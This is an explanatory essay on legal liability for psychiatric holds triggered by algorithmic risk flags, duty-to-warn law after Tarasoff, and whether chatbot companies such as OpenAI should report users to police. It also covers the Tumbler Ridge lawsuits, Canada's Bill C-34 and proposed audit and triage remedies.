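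Legislatures give people who carry out holds some protection from liability, often called good-faith immunity, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't decide an emergency. Section 5278 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code protects people who detain someone "in accordance with the law", but a doctor who holds a calm patient on a risk rating alone may lack probable cause and therefore lose that immunity. Florida's Baker Act protects those who comply with it in good faith but expressly leaves them liable for negligence. In England and Wales, section 139 of the Mental Health Act 1983 excludes liability unless someone acted in bad faith or without reasonable care, and a patient needs the High Court's permission to sue an individual. Section 139 does not protect NHS bodies.

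Civil rights claims depend partly on who employs the doctor. Section 1983 covers people acting for the state, which includes doctors at public hospitals such as Bellevue. The Second Circuit held in *McGugan v. Aldana-Bernier* (2014) that staff at a private hospital who forcibly medicated and hospitalized a patient were not acting for the state. In its first *Jensen* decision (2000), the Ninth Circuit held that Dr. Robbins was acting for the state because he worked so closely with the county, and it refused him qualified immunity. Two people held on the same evidence may therefore have different claims if an ambulance takes one to a public hospital and the other to a private one.

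### Releasing against a flag, and holding because of one

If a doctor releases a flagged man and he kills himself two days later, his family's lawyer will show the jury the "high risk" screen and a record that the doctor closed it. The flag is evidence that she could have foreseen the death, but it does not prove she was careless. Her best defense is to show what she asked in the examination, what he answered, whom she phoned, and why the plan for the night seemed safe. No US appeals court appears to have decided such a case.

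An English case shows that even a low risk can create a duty to act. Melanie Rabone, 24, was a voluntary psychiatric patient who had tried to kill herself. In April 2005 a doctor allowed her two days' home leave despite her parents' worries, and she hanged herself the next day. Expert evidence put her risk of suicide at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% by the third. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that this risk was real and immediate and that the trust had violated her right to life by failing to act on it.

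That 5% is not directly comparable with the 5.2% for veterans flagged by REACH VET, which covers suicide attempts as well as deaths over a month. For deaths alone, the figure was 0.054%. The experts in *Rabone* were also estimating the danger to one patient, already in the trust's care, whose recent history and condition they knew in detail.

Suppose the doctor holds the man because of the flag, and a colleague releases him the next morning. The man may have lost a day's pay and some trust in doctors, but his damages are probably small. The doctor may have immunity, and the man may struggle to find a lawyer. He also cannot prove that he would have been safe at home, although legally he should not have to.

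Some invented numbers illustrate how this difference affects a doctor who cares only about lawsuits. If a death after release has a 20% chance of leading to a claim that costs $500,000, its expected cost is $100,000. If an unnecessary hold has a 1% chance of leading to a claim that costs $20,000, its expected cost is $200. If a hold would prevent the death, she minimizes her expected cost by detaining anyone whose risk of dying if released is above about 0.2%. An equally rough calculation that considered only harm to the patient put the threshold at about 17%, some 80 times higher.

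Real doctors have other motives, and the law does not always favor detention. Section 5154 of California's code protects the responsible psychiatrist from liability for the actions of a patient released within the first 72 hours, if the facility has met its assessment duties. A doctor who examines properly and releases for good reasons has a strong defense nearly anywhere. But she has to trust that defense when she makes the decision, perhaps at three in the morning, and most mental health clinicians in the surveys described earlier already considered a missed case worse than a false alarm.

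#### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with software

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who overrides a correct warning is more likely to be held liable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 US adults a story about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed version, about 73% sided with the patient if software had detected the bleed, compared with 56% if there was no software and 50% if the software had missed it too. Participants tended to be more lenient when they were told how often the software raised false alarms.

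Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Accepting the software's advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting its advice to depart from standard care gave her no similar protection.

Neither experiment involved detention, and the participants read a short story instead of hearing two weeks of evidence, as a jury might. A missed bleed also differs from a suicide after release, because the bleed was already on the scan. The result about false alarms is still useful. Jurors will know only about the one flag that turned out to be right unless the hospital records the positive predictive value beside each flag, which gives its doctors evidence that most flagged people in the same position would have been safe.

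### Warning the person a patient has threatened

Doctors may also owe a duty to people who are not their patients. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) recounts the California case that established this duty, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar told his doctors at a university hospital that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed confinement and notified the campus police. The police found him rational, accepted his promise to stay away from her and let him go, and he later killed her.

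The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person if they conclude, or should conclude, that a patient is likely to seriously hurt that person. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 only permit therapists to disclose threats, and four recognize no such duty.

This duty does not have to push doctors toward detention, because a therapist in California can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police. A doctor who finds no grounds for a hold can therefore release a man and still warn his former girlfriend.

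A threat that reaches a therapist through an algorithmic flag raises a newer problem because the patient did not tell the therapist directly. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that a therapist may have to act on a threat reported by the patient's father. A message forwarded by a chatbot company might create the same duty, but *Ewing* involved a close relative who knew the patient and was trying to help with his treatment.

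### Should a chatbot company have to tell the police?

OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account has led lawyers to ask whether *Tarasoff* should cover companies. Lior favors a narrow duty, starting with conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. She finds the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because people at the company had also reviewed the content. In such a case, a court could apply ordinary negligence law and ask whether the company responded reasonably to what it knew, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product or explain how the model produced its answers.

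Lior adds that a therapist who warns someone must break a strong promise of confidentiality, whereas chatbot companies have promised their users much less. That makes a duty to warn easier to impose on the companies. The argument is uncomfortable because many people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, and weak privacy law is a poor reason to reduce their privacy further.

Human review is a sensible place for the duty to begin, because a scanner that nobody checks will report jokes and short stories. But it also gives companies a reason to review less, since they could then avoid the duty. Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness. She cites the case of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father is suing Google over his suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. If no employee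 read those flags, a duty that begins with human review would cover the case only if the failure to review was itself negligent.

The hardest problem is that many alarming users never name a victim. Therapists' duties usually concern someone identifiable, and Poddar's doctors knew Tatiana Tarasoff's name. A duty limited to credible threats of imminent violence would add little to what OpenAI says it already reports. A duty that covered the Tumbler Ridge account as it looked in June 2025 would have to extend to people with no known target or date, most of whom will never attack anyone.

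The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes requiring chatbot companies to report users to the police. Low reporting thresholds could expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse", and companies would have to watch their users more closely to comply. He argues that the same reasoning would also apply to companies that carry emails and text messages or store private documents. He would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

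Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, takes a less absolute position. In a speech quoted in Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), he said the country must protect people from imminent harm in a way that includes "appropriate thresholds". That leaves room for some mandatory reports, and the disagreement is mostly about where to set the threshold.

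Companies will probably over-report if they face the same lopsided incentives as doctors. A family can sue a company over a single attack it failed to report, while someone visited by police over a story may never learn why the police came. Any reporting duty should therefore also carry penalties for careless reports, such as those that leave out the chatbot's replies or the reviewer's doubts.

### Lawsuits and bills

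The first family sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge in March 2026. After 30 more suits in early September, the company faced over 50 claims about deaths and harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

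The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. If the province proves this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The complaint also says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". *Tarasoff* is a reason for caution about that claim, because Poddar's doctors did call the police and he still killed Tarasoff.

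OpenAI has given two main reasons to dismiss the cases. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued in September that they belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the cases concern the province's policing, schools and gun laws. OpenAI has also argued that it had no duty to alert the police. That motion is several weeks old, but a mostly unredacted version became public only on December 7, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report.

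OpenAI says it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a "readily identifiable person". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers may help defend the chatbot's behavior. On whether OpenAI had a duty to report, they can support either side, because hundreds of recommendations to get help also suggest that the software kept detecting a problem.

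The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, appears not to have ruled on either argument. On December 3 she refused to keep the attacker's conversations secret, apart from narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That federal law restricts the disclosure of users' messages but permits it when a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If the Act does not cover chatbots, its good-faith protection may not be available to a company that reports the wrong person.

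In Florida, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University planned in April 2025 and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Florida and California judges could reach different answers because each state has its own negligence law.

#### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced an online safety bill in June 2026 that would not require companies to report users to the police, although British Columbia had asked for this requirement. The federal minister, Marc Miller, told the province's attorney general that he preferred guidelines on when platforms should report, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A separate bill on police access to data, C-22, does not require reports either.

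The first-reading text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The company would also have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria it uses, if any, to decide when to notify the police, how many notifications it made and to which agencies. This reporting requirement covers only danger to other people, so the figures would leave out reports about suicide alone.

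Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on the bill, starting the week of November 16. The bill's text may therefore change.

No US federal law appears to require chatbot companies to report threats of violence, although they must report child sexual abuse material they discover. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, but does not require them to call the police. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

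### When each check relies on the next

A group of careful people can still make a careless decision if each expects someone else to catch the mistakes. Suppose a company reviewer, a school official or police supervisor, an officer and a doctor check each false alarm in turn, and their mistakes are independent. If each catches 80% of false alarms, 16 of 10,000 get past all four. If each relaxes because three others are also checking, and catches just 30%, 2,401 get through.

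Their mistakes will not be fully independent, since all four may be reading the same sentence without its context, so the later checks are less useful than the first calculation suggests. A flag can also look more reliable each time someone passes it on, and the doctor may assume that three people have already confirmed it when none has spoken to the patient.

The same thing can happen when the danger is real. Poddar's doctors told the police, and the police relied on his promise to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff, but nobody warned her. The doctors and the police had each done something, and each could say that someone else should have done more.

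Courts can hold several people responsible for the same harm, so passing a case to someone else is not a complete defense. The judges in *Bolmer* rejected a psychiatrist's attempt to place all responsibility for the commitment on the hospital. However, a patient first has to find out who did what. The doctor's name is on the form, but the reviewer may work for a contractor in another state, the company may keep its criteria secret, and the police report may contain only the words "subject is suicidal".

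### Does the nearest human take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system takes the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, though the control room's design had misled them.

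The examining physician partly fits this description. She did not choose the software, cannot see how a company reached its rating, and may have ten minutes and a full waiting room. Medical boards still hold her responsible for how she uses the software. If she misses an infection because two alerts about suicide and violence filled her screen, an investigation that blames only her will leave the same display in place for the next doctor.

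But Elish writes about people who had little control over what happened. A doctor who decides on a hold can question the patient, phone his sister and send him home, and the law gives her that power because someone has to make the decision. She is to blame if she signs without examining him. It would be unfair to blame her for a company cutting the chatbot's replies out of the record, or for a hospital giving her no time to ask for them.

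Elish's argument also fits a missed danger better than a wrongful hold. After a death, the doctor who closed the alert is an obvious person to sue. If a hold was unjustified, immunity and small damages may protect the doctor from most of the consequences, leaving the patient to suffer for everyone's mistakes.

### What each remedy would fix

Geist wants companies to disclose the standards they use to escalate a case and how many reports they make to the authorities each year. Users would then know what they are risking, and an officer could tell whether a referral means the company found a plan or could not rule one out. A lawyer could also check whether the company had followed its own rule. Because someone planning an attack might learn which words to avoid, a company could publish the standard without the exact phrases its software looks for. Publishing the threshold would not, however,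 show how often the people who cross it are dangerous.

Outcome reports need to link each flag to what happened afterwards: whether police visited, whether they took the person to hospital, whether the examiner found grounds for a hold, and whether anyone later came to harm. Polk County's 72 hospitalizations would be much more informative with those facts. Bill C-34 would not provide them. Its reporting requirement covers the number of police notifications but not their results, and although approved researchers could request company data, the bill forbids companies to tell them the circumstances of a notification.

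Companies could not produce these reports alone, because they have no right to hospital records. A public health agency could link the records confidentially and publish totals. Readers should not count every release as a false alarm or every hold as a correct flag, since a person who was released may have needed help but not detention, and a doctor who ordered a hold may have copied the flag.

A crisis clinician who works for neither the company nor the police could triage flags first, by reading the conversation and phoning the person. Someone with medical training would then make the first contact, which police officers often make now. This would prevent some unnecessary visits and give the doctor a better report when a visit was necessary. The clinician would need the authority to close a case and a duty to write down why. Without both, she would be a fifth person for the other four to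 rely on. Emergencies would still have to go straight to the police or an ambulance.

Outside auditors could reread a random sample of flags, including those that reviewers dismissed, and check whether similar messages led to similar decisions. Cai also wants audits of school software for racial and other bias, and independent research on whether the software prevents harm at all. Missed cases would be harder to study. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 contained a serious threat, auditors would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. They could instead insert test messages and count how many the software and its reviewers detect.

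None of these measures would change the doctor's own incentives, but a legislature could do so by making immunity depend on the examination. A doctor who examined the patient in person, checked the flagged words and recorded her reasons would have the same protection whether she held him or sent him home. A doctor who relied on the rating alone would have no immunity.
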